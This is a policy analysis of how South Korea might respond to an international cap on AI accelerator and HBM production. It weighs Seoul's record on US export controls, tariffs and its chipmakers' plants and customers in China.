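It is hard to tell how much of Micron's lost sales in China Samsung and SK Hynix replaced. There was a glut of memory chips, so both had chips to spare and a strong reason to sell them, but Chinese demand was also weak. In October 2025 Reuters reported that Micron planned to stop supplying server chips to data centres in China, and counted both companies among those that had gained from Micron's troubles there.

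Washington granted the Korean plants VEU status in October 2023, five months after Jang's statement, so if it was displeased, it did not show this in its equipment permissions.

### The request for matching controls

In March 2024 American officials asked South Korea to restrict exports of chipmaking equipment and technology to China. The request covered logic chips more advanced than 14 nanometres and DRAM more advanced than 18 nanometres, according to *U.S. pushes South Korea to follow its lead and tighten export controls* (Hawkins and Kim, 2024). These restrictions would have roughly matched the US controls of 2022. American officials also wanted allies to limit repairs, spare parts and chemicals for Chinese chipmakers. They hoped for an agreement before a G7 summit in June.

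Korean officials were unsure whether to agree. They feared that China, South Korea's largest trading partner, might penalise Samsung and SK Hynix. The day after news of the request broke, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman called on Seoul to make "independent decisions". The Korean trade minister, Cheong Inkyo, had said in March that the government was reviewing its controls through a multinational framework and that any new ones would take months.

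The request mattered most to Korean toolmakers such as Hanmi Semiconductor and Jusung Engineering. Hanmi makes machines that bond HBM dies together, so a cap that restricted HBM equipment would also affect the company.

In September the US official Alan Estevez raised the issue again, asking South Korea to adopt new American controls on quantum computers, advanced chipmaking equipment and 3D printing (Asia Business Daily). In the same speech, he urged Korean companies to keep their HBM for the United States and its allies.

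South Korea had not matched the main US controls by early 2025, according to *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*, a survey by the American think tank CSIS. None of the allies surveyed had publicly put Chinese AI and chip companies on a restricted list as the United States had. Only Taiwan had anything close to a China-wide control on advanced chips.

CSIS did not think a lack of legal powers could fully explain Seoul's response to these requests. South Korea can restrict goods that no multilateral agreement covers, and it has some power to restrict particular buyers. It has also used a law on industrial technology many times to stop companies from transferring know-how to China, in order to protect Korean companies from competitors, even when the know-how had no direct link to weapons. Seoul is therefore willing to restrict technology exports to China when Korean industry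 benefits.

### The HBM rule and the end of VEU status

In December 2024 the United States stopped waiting for an agreement and extended US law to HBM and chipmaking equipment exported from South Korea. South Korea's industry ministry expected only a limited effect on Korean companies and said it would keep talking to Washington. The companies appear to have complied once the rule took effect, though Samsung had rushed HBM to China beforehand.

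CSIS reported that South Korea might win an exemption if it adopted equivalent controls. Seoul had not done so when CSIS published its survey, but this is weak evidence that it disliked the terms, because the political crisis at the time would have made any new export policy hard to negotiate. Yoon declared martial law on 3 December, the day after the US issued the rule, and parliament impeached him eleven days later. South Korea then had no elected president in office until Lee Jae-myung won the June 2025 election.

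Less than three months after taking office, Lee met President Trump in Washington on 25 August 2025 and said in a speech there that South Korea could no longer rely on the United States for security while relying on China for its economy. Four days later, the US Commerce Department announced that it would revoke the VEU status of the Korean-owned plants in China.

South Korea's industry ministry said it had stressed to the department how much the plants mattered to the world's chip supply, and promised to work to limit the harm to Korean companies. Seoul did not threaten to retaliate. In December Washington issued the annual licences for 2026. South Korea probably deserves some credit for that, but US officials also wanted to reduce their own paperwork.

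The episode may have led Seoul to doubt that closer ties with Washington would protect the plants. In July, CSIS's *How AI Cooperation Can Save the U.S.-ROK Trade Talks* had proposed that the United States exempt Korean companies with VEU status from licensing as part of a wider AI partnership, but Washington did nearly the opposite the following month.

### Tariffs, factories and submarines

In 2026 the main American demand was that Korean chipmakers build more factories in the United States. Under a 2025 agreement, South Korea would invest $350 billion in American manufacturing and the United States would lower its tariffs on Korean goods to 15 percent. Washington also promised that any chip tariffs would be no less favourable to South Korea than to competitors with a comparable volume of chip trade.

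Seoul has relied on that promise ever since. When Trump put a 25 percent tariff on some AI accelerators in January 2026, South Korea's presidential office cited the promise and said it would seek favourable terms for memory, Yang reported. The trade minister, Yeo Han-koo, expected little immediate harm because the tariff excluded memory, but warned that it was "not yet time to be reassured". Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was already threatening tariffs of up to 100 percent on Korean chipmakers that did not expand production in the United States.

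In September the industry minister, Kim Jung-kwan, said the tariff talks were proceeding on the understanding that South Korea would not be put at a disadvantage (The Korea Times' *Chip tariff talks with US based on understanding Korea won't be disadvantaged* (2026)). The Next Web's *South Korea confirms chip investment talks with US as tariff threat grows* points out that the no-disadvantage clause promises only equal treatment, so the United States could still tax every foreign chipmaker at the same high rate. American officials could also argue that TSMC deserves better terms because it has invested more. One Korean analysis found that Samsung and SK Hynix would need to invest about six and a half times as much in the United States to match TSMC.

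Lee addressed the demand at a press conference on 18 September, the Korean news site iNews24 reported. He said both companies were already building plants in the United States, and that any expansion was partly for their managers to decide and partly a matter of national industrial strategy. He promised to respect the companies' views while protecting the national interest. On the $350 billion, he said South Korea would back only projects that made commercial sense. His negotiators had argued for that condition until the morning of his second summit with Trump. He was also reopening some terms that officials had described as nearly settled, because he found them hard to accept.

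The talks go beyond trade. A presidential official told reporters that negotiations over South Korea's planned nuclear-powered submarines had stalled and that the various issues were "sometimes affecting each other". Seoul could therefore ask for progress on the submarines, or something else unrelated to chips, in return for accepting a cap, and Washington could threaten to hold up the submarines if Seoul refused.

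### The American complaint about Korean capacity

The closest precedent for a cap is an American trade investigation into overproduction. In November 2026 the US Trade Representative found that 14 economies had policies that created excess manufacturing capacity and burdened American commerce (USTR, 2026). One of its main Korean examples was a planned group of four chip fabs in the southwest. Samsung and SK Hynix have each pledged 400 trillion won ($298.8 billion) to the project, according to *President defends state backing for chip industry against US tariff scheme* (Yi, 2026).

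USTR objected to tax breaks and to state support for the fabs' power and water. It also criticised South Korea's goal of exporting $200 billion of chips a year by 2030, and argued that state aid helped two Korean companies take more than 70 percent of the world DRAM market. Higher prices have already pushed exports far above the $200 billion goal.

The proposed penalty is a tariff that would raise total duties on Korean goods to 15 percent, or as much as 25 percent if talks failed to satisfy Washington. Chips, cars and steel would be exempt because they fall under separate tariffs (정, *美, 과잉생산 관세...한국 15% 상한 유지 25% 인상 가능성 열어둬*, 2026). USTR will take written comments until 5 January 2027 and hold a hearing on 25 January. Japan, Taiwan, the European Union and Switzerland would also have a 15 percent ceiling, while China's rate could reach 40 percent if its trade truce with Washington collapsed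 (The Korea Times, *US proposes tariffs over excess production, retains 15% cap*, 2026).

South Korea had been contesting the charge since the spring, first in written comments and then at a hearing in May. After the November finding, the industry ministry said it was "not considering any drastic changes" to its industrial policies (Jie, *Korea stands by industrial policy after US tariff proposal*, 2026). Kim said that keeping the 15 percent rate would be "more than a good result". On 1 December the government met company representatives to plan their response (The Korea Herald, *Govt, industry discuss US tariffs targeting excess capacity*, 2026).

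Seoul's arguments are somewhat inconsistent. The ministry told Washington that companies decide what to build in response to demand (Lee, 2026, *Korea challenges US claims of state-led overcapacity*). Three days later the president said, "We're past the point where we can simply leave things to companies". He also argued that chips were scarce, not oversupplied (Faisal, 2026, *South Korea Pushes Back as US Threatens 25% Tariffs Over Chip Buildout*). His remarks would make it harder for Seoul to respond to a proposed cap by leaving the decision to the companies, as it did with the Micron request.

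The threatened tariff may also be too small to change Korean chip policy. If the goods it covers were worth $50 billion a year, a figure invented for illustration, the extra ten percentage points would cost $5 billion a year, and American buyers would pay some of that. SK Hynix alone now earns many times that amount in a quarter. But the companies that paid the tariff would not be the ones that profited from the new fabs, so they might press the government to compromise.

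Lee Jong-hwan, a professor of chip engineering at Sangmyung University, thinks Washington's complaint reflects a wish for more factories on American soil, not necessarily for less memory. He advises Seoul to go ahead with its own plants while being flexible about building more in the United States. That compromise would satisfy both governments in a trade dispute, but it would be no use under a cap, because it would raise world output.

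Outside the chip industry, ten South Korean petrochemical companies signed a government-backed agreement in August 2025 to cut their capacity to make ethylene and related chemicals by up to a quarter. USTR cites Seoul's acceptance of the need for cuts as evidence of overcapacity (Financial News, 2026). At USTR's May hearing, Korean officials described the restructuring as voluntary and led by the companies, according to Asia Business Daily's *Government Attends USTR 'Section 301' Hearing, Emphasizes 'Market Principles'*.

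The petrochemical deal shows that Seoul can get competing companies to cut output together. But those companies were losing money, partly because of new Chinese plants, and hoped that lower output would help them recover. HBM makers cannot meet demand, so a similar deal for memory would be much easier to reach during a slump.

### What Lee's government has told Washington and Beijing

Lee's main public message about chips is that South Korea should make more. In June 2026, when he announced the southwestern fabs, he said the country had to secure "overwhelming" supply capacity in advance because existing sites were nearing their limits (Financial News). His government also wants more domestic computing power. In October 2025, Nvidia announced plans to supply the Korean government and Korean companies with more than 260,000 accelerators.

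Lee and his ministers did not address an international limit on AI chips or computing power in any of these statements, so Seoul's view of one has to be inferred. A Korean AI law that took effect in January 2026 imposes safety duties on developers of models trained with at least 10^26 calculations, but it does not limit how much computing power they may use or how many chips anyone may make.

Lee has met Xi Jinping at least twice, in the Korean city of Gyeongju in November 2025 and in Beijing in January 2026. Xi proposed closer cooperation in AI and other new industries, but neither meeting appears to have produced a public commitment on chips, so a cap would not seem to break any promise Lee has made to Beijing.

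Chinese state media have tried to use Korean frustration with Washington. After the dispute over equipment for Dalian became public in November 2026, the Global Times urged Korean chipmakers to resist American pressure, according to James Jungbok Lee's *US chip strategy can't succeed without South Korea* (2026). Lee argues that Beijing's motives are obvious but that Washington really has neglected the companies' commercial interests.

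South Korea has nevertheless joined several US-led groups besides Chip 4. Since 2022 it has held a regular supply-chain dialogue with the US Commerce Department, with a working group on export controls for goods that have both civilian and military uses (U.S. Department of Commerce). It belongs to the supply-chain agreement of the Indo-Pacific Economic Framework, and in December 2025 it signed the Pax Silica declaration, a non-binding statement on securing the AI supply chain. None of these commitments limits Korean chip production, but the dialogue would give Washington an established forum for proposing a cap.

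### Does the pattern hold?

The cases broadly suggest that Seoul accepts US law when it applies directly to Korean companies, but avoids adopting similar restrictions itself and bargains for better terms.

| Request or rule | Did US law bind the companies? | Did Seoul adopt its own restriction? | Terms Seoul sought or received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip 4, 2022 | No | No | A group that did not exclude China |
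| Micron's customers, 2023 | No | No | None in public |
| Equipment controls, 2024 | Partly, until December | Not by early 2025 | More time |
| HBM rule, December 2024 | Yes | Not by early 2025 | Possible exemption not taken up by then |
| End of VEU status, 2025 | Yes | Not asked to | Annual licences |
| Chip capacity, 2026 | No, but tariffs threatened | No | A 15 percent tariff ceiling |

When Seoul had a choice, it generally avoided restricting its companies. The cases in which US law applied directly are little evidence of what it wants, because Samsung and SK Hynix cannot run their fabs without American equipment and the government had no realistic way to defy the rules.

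Seoul's response on Russia is the clearest exception. After the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the United States restricted exports to Russia of chips, computers and many other goods, including foreign goods made with American technology, but exempted countries that adopted similar controls. South Korea was not on the first list of exempt countries, so it quickly announced its own controls and obtained an exemption in early March.

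The offer was much like the one CSIS described for HBM and equipment nearly three years later, but South Korea's response was very different. Russia bought only about 1.5 percent of South Korea's exports, far less than China. Many allies were also acting at the same time, and Seoul had a working government. The comparison suggests that South Korea will match American controls if the cost is low and the exemption is worth having.

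The companies have sometimes been more cautious than the law required. In March 2024 the Financial Times reported that Samsung and SK Hynix had stopped selling their used chipmaking machines because they feared that some would reach China and anger Washington. SK Hynix has also bargained with Washington on its own, over Solidigm's New York plants and the machines for Dalian, but it failed even though it offered something Washington wanted.

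### How well the record applies to a cap

The record covers only a few cases, under two quite different governments. Yoon generally sided with Washington, while Lee has tried to repair relations with Beijing. Much of the bargaining was private, so Seoul may have made promises on Micron or equipment that neither side announced.

A cap would also differ in cost from the HBM rule, which left Samsung and SK Hynix free to sell the same HBM to other customers. Under a cap, the companies could use the spare wafers to make ordinary DRAM, but Seoul would still have to restrict a product in which its companies lead the world. Seoul's tolerance of the HBM rule is therefore poor evidence that it would accept a cap.

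South Korea would probably also have to pass a law to enforce a cap, because existing US rules do not limit output. Seoul has tended to leave chip restrictions to Washington and the companies, but that would not be enough for a cap. In this respect, its past reluctance to adopt restrictions is a bad sign.

Korean officials hesitated over Chip 4 and the equipment controls mainly because they feared Beijing's reaction, and that fear would largely disappear if China joined the cap. If Washington and Beijing both supported a cap, South Korea would be more likely to anger China by refusing than by agreeing. Seoul has not faced a joint request from the two governments over chips, so its past behaviour is a better guide to how it would treat a producers' alliance without China than to how it would treat a cap that included China.

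## Would exposure to China make South Korea refuse a cap?

The Chinese plants and customers of Samsung and SK Hynix would probably not be enough on their own to make South Korea refuse a cap on AI chips. They would matter most if governments formed a producers' alliance without China and also restricted trade in ordinary memory. In some other cases, the same exposure could make Seoul more likely to accept. The argument that it would refuse has four premises:

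1. A cap would cost South Korea income or assets that depend on China.
2. Beijing would oppose the cap and could punish Seoul at a cost that China could bear.
3. South Korea would lose more through China than Washington could impose or offer.
4. Seoul is free to refuse.

Even if all four were true, China might not be the deciding factor, because Seoul might refuse anyway to protect its HBM income. Let H be the yearly loss from making less HBM, C the expected loss through China, and W the value of what Washington could offer South Korea for joining or take away for refusing. Seoul gains from joining if W is greater than H + C. China therefore changes Seoul's decision only if W is between H and H + C.

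Suppose H is $10 billion. In a memory shortage, the boycott in the earlier example would cost the Korean companies about $38 billion over a year. If Seoul put the chance of a boycott at one in four, C would be $9.6 billion, and China would change the decision only if W were between $10 billion and $19.6 billion. In a glut, the boycott would cost about $50 billion a year, and Beijing would be more willing to impose it. If the chance were three in four, the top of that range would rise to about $48 billion. These figures are invented, but they show that the range in which China matters depends on the memory market.

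### What the cap itself would cost in China

The first premise looks strong judged only by the size of Korean sales and plants in China. The Chinese analyst Tian Feng told Ma that China was a "cash flow engine and cost anchor" that helped Korean chipmakers through downturns. On that view, anything that weakened their plants in China would also reduce their investment at home.

But a cap on accelerators and HBM would affect almost none of this business. The plants do not appear to make HBM, and US rules already keep Korean HBM out of China. Tian's description also fits a slump better than the market of late 2026. Samsung's Xi'an subsidiary made about as much net profit in all of 2025 as SK Hynix made in operating profit each day in the third quarter of 2026. The subsidiary presumably earns more now that prices have risen, but neither company needs its Chinese plants to pay for new fabs in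 Korea.

Exposure to China might make South Korea refuse a cap that came with other rules, and governments would be unlikely to adopt one without them. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, for example, would require authorisation for sales of ordinary memory to non-members and might restrict new machines for Wuxi. But Seoul's reason to refuse would then be those clauses, which it could try to negotiate away. Without them, a cap could even increase Korean sales to Chinese factories.

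### Whether Beijing would punish Seoul

Beijing has punished South Korea before for a decision Seoul made with Washington. In July 2016 Seoul agreed to host THAAD, an American missile-defence system. Beijing complained that its radar could reach deep into China. The Korean company Lotte gave up land for the site, and in 2017 Chinese officials closed most of its supermarkets in China, usually citing fire safety. Chinese travel agencies stopped selling group tours to South Korea, and the number of Chinese visitors roughly halved that year. The Hyundai Research Institute, a Korean think tank, estimated that the dispute would cost South Korea 8.5 trillion won in 2017 and China 1.1 trillion.

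But Beijing chose targets that China could easily do without, and they did not include memory chips. South Korea's exports to China rose in 2017, led by chips. A boycott of Korean memory would hurt China far more, at least in a shortage.

Beijing could also leave memory chips alone and restrict tourism, cosmetics or pop music instead. Seoul's fear would then have little to do with chips, because South Korea would face the same threat even if Samsung and SK Hynix had never built anything in China. The draft controls on NAND technology that Downing described are an exception, because Beijing could use them against the chipmakers with little harm to itself.

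South Korea kept THAAD despite China's punishment. Relations improved in October 2017, after the South Korean foreign minister said the country was not considering more THAAD batteries and would not join an American missile-defence network. South Korea could offer China similar assurances about a cap, such as a promise not to restrict ordinary memory.

Beijing also might not oppose a cap. If South Korea, Taiwan, Japan and the United States limited their own output, American AI companies would get fewer new accelerators while Chinese chipmakers kept expanding, which Beijing might quietly welcome. It would have more reason to object to the accompanying rules, such as tighter controls on equipment for CXMT or a ban on imports of Chinese HBM. Seoul would want those rules as protection against CXMT, so its own demands could provoke the punishment it fears from Beijing.

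### What Washington could impose or offer

China buys far more Korean chips directly than the United States does. That is the main evidence for the third premise.

Washington's tariff threats may also be weaker than they sound. The proposed tariff over excess capacity would add at most 2.5 percentage points to the duty on Korean goods that already face a 12.5 percent tariff over forced labour, according to The Korea Times' *US proposes excess capacity tariffs on Korean goods within agreed 15% ceiling* (2026). President Trump's threat of tariffs of up to 300 percent was vague. He said the rate would depend on the industry, according to Lee's *Samsung, SK caught in US chip tariff crossfire* (2026).

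If Washington applied a 300 percent tariff to memory and suppliers passed it all on, American buyers would pay four times the current price. Micron could not replace the Korean chips. So in a shortage, an American tariff on memory has much the same weakness as a Chinese boycott.

Washington has other forms of leverage that would do less damage to its own interests. It can cut the quantities allowed under the annual licences for the Korean plants in China. It also has influence over the American companies that buy most Korean HBM. In *Why is Korea an indispensable ally of US?*, Park (2026) expects Samsung and SK Hynix to meet nearly 80 percent of Nvidia's demand for HBM. Nvidia could not easily do without them, which also gives Washington a reason to bargain.

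The same column notes that South Korea hosts Camp Humphreys, the largest American military base overseas. Beijing cannot offer Seoul comparable protection against North Korea. Washington probably wouldn't threaten to withdraw troops over memory chips, but it could offer progress on the stalled talks about nuclear-powered submarines. Washington may also have some say over the planned chip cluster in the southwest, because Yi reports that Seoul wants to use land at Gwangju Air Base, which the US Air Force also uses.

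Japan's example shows that an ally with many Chinese customers may still agree to American requests. In 2023 the United States persuaded Japan to restrict exports of important chipmaking equipment, even though exposure to China was a central objection and some Japanese officials and executives feared retaliation and lost sales (Sojun Park, 2026, *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work*). However, Japan gave up only some of its sales, which is a smaller sacrifice than a limit on total output.

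The third premise is strongest if Washington cares little about a cap. Trump rejected a slowdown in AI development in September 2026, and an American government that shared his view would use little of its leverage. W would then be close to zero, and Seoul could refuse a cap without needing China as a reason.

### Whether Seoul could refuse

South Korea is a sovereign country and could refuse a cap. No existing US rule limits how much HBM its companies may make at home. If other countries capped their HBM output and South Korea did not, Samsung and SK Hynix could make up much of the shortfall, which would weaken the cap.

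If South Korea refused a cap, however, it could face new trade restrictions. Under the draft treaty, members would normally refuse to sell AI chips, or the equipment for making them, to countries that stayed out. Members would also need authorisation to sell those countries equipment for making other advanced chips. If the United States joined and South Korea did not, SK Hynix would need permission for American machines going to its plants in Cheongju, South Korea, as well as those in Wuxi, China. South Korea would also struggle to get the AI chips it wants for its data centres.

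Taiwan could limit the value of a refusal too, by restricting the leading-edge logic that HBM depends on.

The members would also suffer if they cut South Korea off, because their phones and servers depend on ordinary memory from the same fabs. That would give Seoul room to bargain. Its record since 2022 suggests that it would be more likely to respond at first by delaying and asking for better terms than by accepting the cap or refusing it outright.

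### A South Korea with no business in China

If Samsung and SK Hynix had built their Chinese plants in Korea and could sell the memory they now send to China elsewhere at the same price, Beijing would have very little hold over their sales or plants. Even then, a cap would cut into their HBM business.

Seoul would also still want to build more fabs. It plans a $576 billion chip cluster in the southwest (Teo 2026, *South Korea's chip cluster strategy to stay ahead in AI race*). President Lee Jae-myung sees such projects as part of a contest among nations. "We can't survive in the global economy unless governments step up," he said in November, as Yi reported.

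The American complaint about excess capacity comes close to a real test of this case. Lee reported that the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, told CNBC that government interventions were "increasing supply overseas without actually increasing consumption overseas". The complaint about new chip plants concerned factories in Korea. Seoul refused to change its plans, but its exposure to China had little to do with that refusal.

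The test is imperfect because Washington wanted South Korea to hold back while American companies kept building. A cap would also restrict Micron, which might make it easier for Seoul to accept.

The draft treaty would also restrict South Korea's own AI developers. It would ban training runs above 10^24 calculations, while South Korea's AI law imposes safety duties only from 10^26, a hundred times higher. Any group of AI chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s would have to be in a facility open to inspectors. South Korea is trying to become a leading AI power, so it would have reason to object to these rules even if it sold no chips to China.

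South Korea would therefore still resist a strict cap, and above all a complete halt to HBM, though it might accept a moderate limit.

If Samsung and SK Hynix had no plants in China, the United States would lose some leverage, because it could not threaten to withhold the annual licences the companies now need to supply them. Beijing can use the plants to press South Korea to stay out of a cap, but Washington can also use them to press it to join. Washington probably has more leverage over the Wuxi plant, because a small cut in an annual licence would hurt the United States much less than closing the plant would hurt China.

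### What would remain if China joined

If China joined the cap, it would have no reason to punish South Korea for joining too. Under the draft treaty, Korean companies could also keep selling ordinary memory in China. Most of the remaining exposure would be to the United States, through its annual licences and a possible veto on new machines for Wuxi.

Seoul would then worry more about CXMT's share of the quota. If total HBM output stayed fixed, China's share rose from 3 to 15 percent, and the other makers cut output in proportion, Samsung and SK Hynix would lose about an eighth of their HBM output. Counterpoint forecasts that the two will have 79 percent of the market in 2026, so they would lose almost 10 percentage points of market share.

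CXMT might not be able to use its larger quota at first, because its yields are low and Washington could veto the equipment it would need to expand. Seoul could therefore ask that each year's unused quota go to other members.

If China joined the treaty, Korean HBM makers could regain a market there. The draft treaty presumes approval for sales of AI chips between members, but Washington would also have to lift its 2024 export rule. Chinese demand might then raise the price of HBM, though it would not raise the Korean quota.

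Seoul would also have to consider that China might later withdraw. The cap would then bind an alliance without China, and CXMT might by then have spent several years building its HBM business under a generous quota. To guard against this, Seoul could ask for a clause suspending South Korea's limits as soon as any major producer left.

### Advice about export controls

Most of the published advice on South Korea's position concerns export controls or factory investment, so it applies to a cap only by analogy.

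ITIF recommended in August 2025 that South Korea reduce its reliance on China and align its export controls with Washington's. It wanted Seoul to restrict advanced technology more carefully while continuing to export to China. In return, South Korea would seek "chips-for-trade" terms that protected its exports from blanket tariffs. ITIF expected that better access to allied markets would gradually make up for lost sales in China.

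The American share of Korean chip exports has since grown from 7.5 percent in 2024 to 18 percent in October 2026. This fits ITIF's expectation, though the AI boom contributed more to the increase than any change in Korean policy did. A cap would slow that boom. AI data centres account for much of the American demand that was supposed to replace China's, so South Korea could follow ITIF's advice on export controls and still have good reason to oppose a cap.

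The Global Times, which wants Korean companies to resist American pressure, accused Washington in November 2026 of "leaving South Korea to bear much of the commercial and strategic cost" of its policies, as quoted by James Jungbok Lee. Its earlier column *Simply following US priorities risks S.Korea's industrial interests* (2026) warned that South Korea could lose control of its industrial development. The column's main example was Samsung's decision to move the headquarters of its American consumer-electronics business from New Jersey to Texas, which is weak evidence because that business does not make chips. The newspaper is a better guide to how Beijing would describe an alliance without China. If Beijing signed a cap itself, the Global Times would presumably urge Seoul to join.

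James Jungbok Lee accepts part of the criticism, because Washington needs investment and cooperation from the companies it is burdening. He is writing about export controls and subsidies, but a cap would require the same companies to cut their output. They have lost their standing permissions in China and failed to get the machines for Dalian, so they would have little reason to trust an American promise of compensation.

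Sojun Park, a postdoctoral associate at MIT, argues that export controls on AI cannot do much to slow China unless allies that make memory and equipment cooperate. He wants Washington to offset the uneven costs its controls impose on them. His argument is even stronger for a cap, because Washington could apply its HBM export rule to Korean factories without Seoul's agreement, but a cap without South Korea would leave about four-fifths of world HBM output unrestricted.

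### Three ways a cap could come about

Seoul's answer would depend on who proposed the cap and how they planned to enforce it. It would probably seek the same four things in each case, but their relative importance would vary.

| What Seoul would seek | US-China agreement | Alliance without China | Limits through US licences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free trade in ordinary memory | Already in the draft treaty for members | Essential, to protect sales to China | A promise that limits on HBM will not spread |
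| Lasting permissions for the Chinese plants | An exemption in the treaty and matching US licences | A guarantee in US law | The main price of compliance |
| Equal limits on Micron and CXMT | A fight over CXMT's share | Limits on Micron, and controls on equipment and HBM trade aimed at CXMT | A US law for Micron; CXMT would stay free |
| A say over quotas | A vote on the Executive Council | A vote as a founding member | A formal role in US licensing decisions |

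### An agreement between Washington and Beijing

If Washington and Beijing agreed on a cap, Seoul would probably join after some hard bargaining. Scher and colleagues, the only ones among these commentators who discuss a cap, expect a coalition led by the two powers to attract nearly every other country, even reluctant ones. The coalition could offer security and access to AI infrastructure, and impose economic sanctions on countries that refused.

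They do not test this prediction on any particular country, and they accept that states with large economies or armies will join only if it suits their interests. But the prediction seems reasonable for South Korea. About 61 percent of South Korea's chip exports went to the United States, mainland China and Hong Kong in October 2026. Refusing would put the country in conflict with both its main military ally and its largest customer.

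South Korea would bargain hardest over its place in the organisation. The draft treaty lets the Executive Council invite other members to its debates and share sensitive information with them, but it does not give them a vote. South Korea would probably get at least this access, but it would want a full vote, which would give it the same veto as the United States and China.

This is also the least likely of the three cases in the near term. Scher and colleagues judged in 2025 that neither government was worried enough to agree to a halt. 정 reports that the two countries' trade truce expires on 10 January 2027.

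### A producers' alliance without China

Seoul would probably delay at first if asked to join an alliance without China, as it did with Chip 4. It might eventually accept a narrow cap that covered only accelerators and HBM. If the alliance also required permission to sell ordinary memory to China, Seoul would probably refuse unless Washington dropped that rule.

Equal treatment for Micron would be almost as important. If Korean HBM output stayed the same while Micron's doubled, the American company's share would rise from about 21 to 35 percent. Washington is already pressing Korean chipmakers to build in the United States, so Seoul might suspect that a cap was really meant to move production there, especially if its quotas favoured American sites. SK Hynix has already broken ground on a $4 billion HBM plant in Indiana, and according to Lee's report on the tariff threats, it aims to mass-produce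 next-generation HBM there from the second half of 2029.

The memory market would affect Seoul's answer in opposite ways. In a slump, the companies would give up less by making less HBM, but Beijing could more credibly threaten a boycott. In a shortage, the reverse would be true. An alliance may never look safe to the government and attractive to the companies at the same time.

Washington could make South Korea more likely to accept a cap by paying some of the cost, as Sojun Park advises. For example, it could compensate the companies for idle stacking machines or promise to make up sales lost in a Chinese boycott. Such a promise would reduce the companies' expected losses in China even if Beijing did not change its behaviour.

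### Limits imposed through American licences

Washington could also try to impose limits on its own by making them a condition of the permissions for the Chinese plants. For instance, the Commerce Department could license spare parts for Wuxi only if SK Hynix kept its HBM output in Korea below a certain level. No known licence contains such a condition. The companies would probably challenge the department's right to impose it, because export licences normally govern where equipment goes and how the buyer uses it.

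If the condition survived, Seoul would probably protest but let the companies comply. SK Hynix would have a strong reason to comply, because losing Wuxi would hurt it much more than cutting its HBM output by a fifth. The Korean government would not have to pass a law or defend the cap to Beijing as its own decision. In this case, exposure to China would make South Korea more likely to accept a cap.

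Samsung would be harder to pressure in this way because its plant at Xi'an makes none of its DRAM. If only SK Hynix accepted the limit, Samsung could take SK Hynix's HBM customers, and much of the reduction in world output would disappear. Washington could affect both companies by extending the condition to American equipment used in Korea, but that would be a much more hostile step against an ally.

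In return, Seoul would want multi-year licences, because Washington could otherwise lower the HBM limit at every renewal. Seoul would also ask Congress to restrict Micron, since a condition on licences for plants in China would not affect Micron, which makes its DRAM elsewhere.

Washington's leverage from these licences should weaken over time, as SK Hynix expands in Korea and depends less on its Wuxi plant. A condition that the company could hardly refuse in 2027 might later cost it more than the plant is worth.
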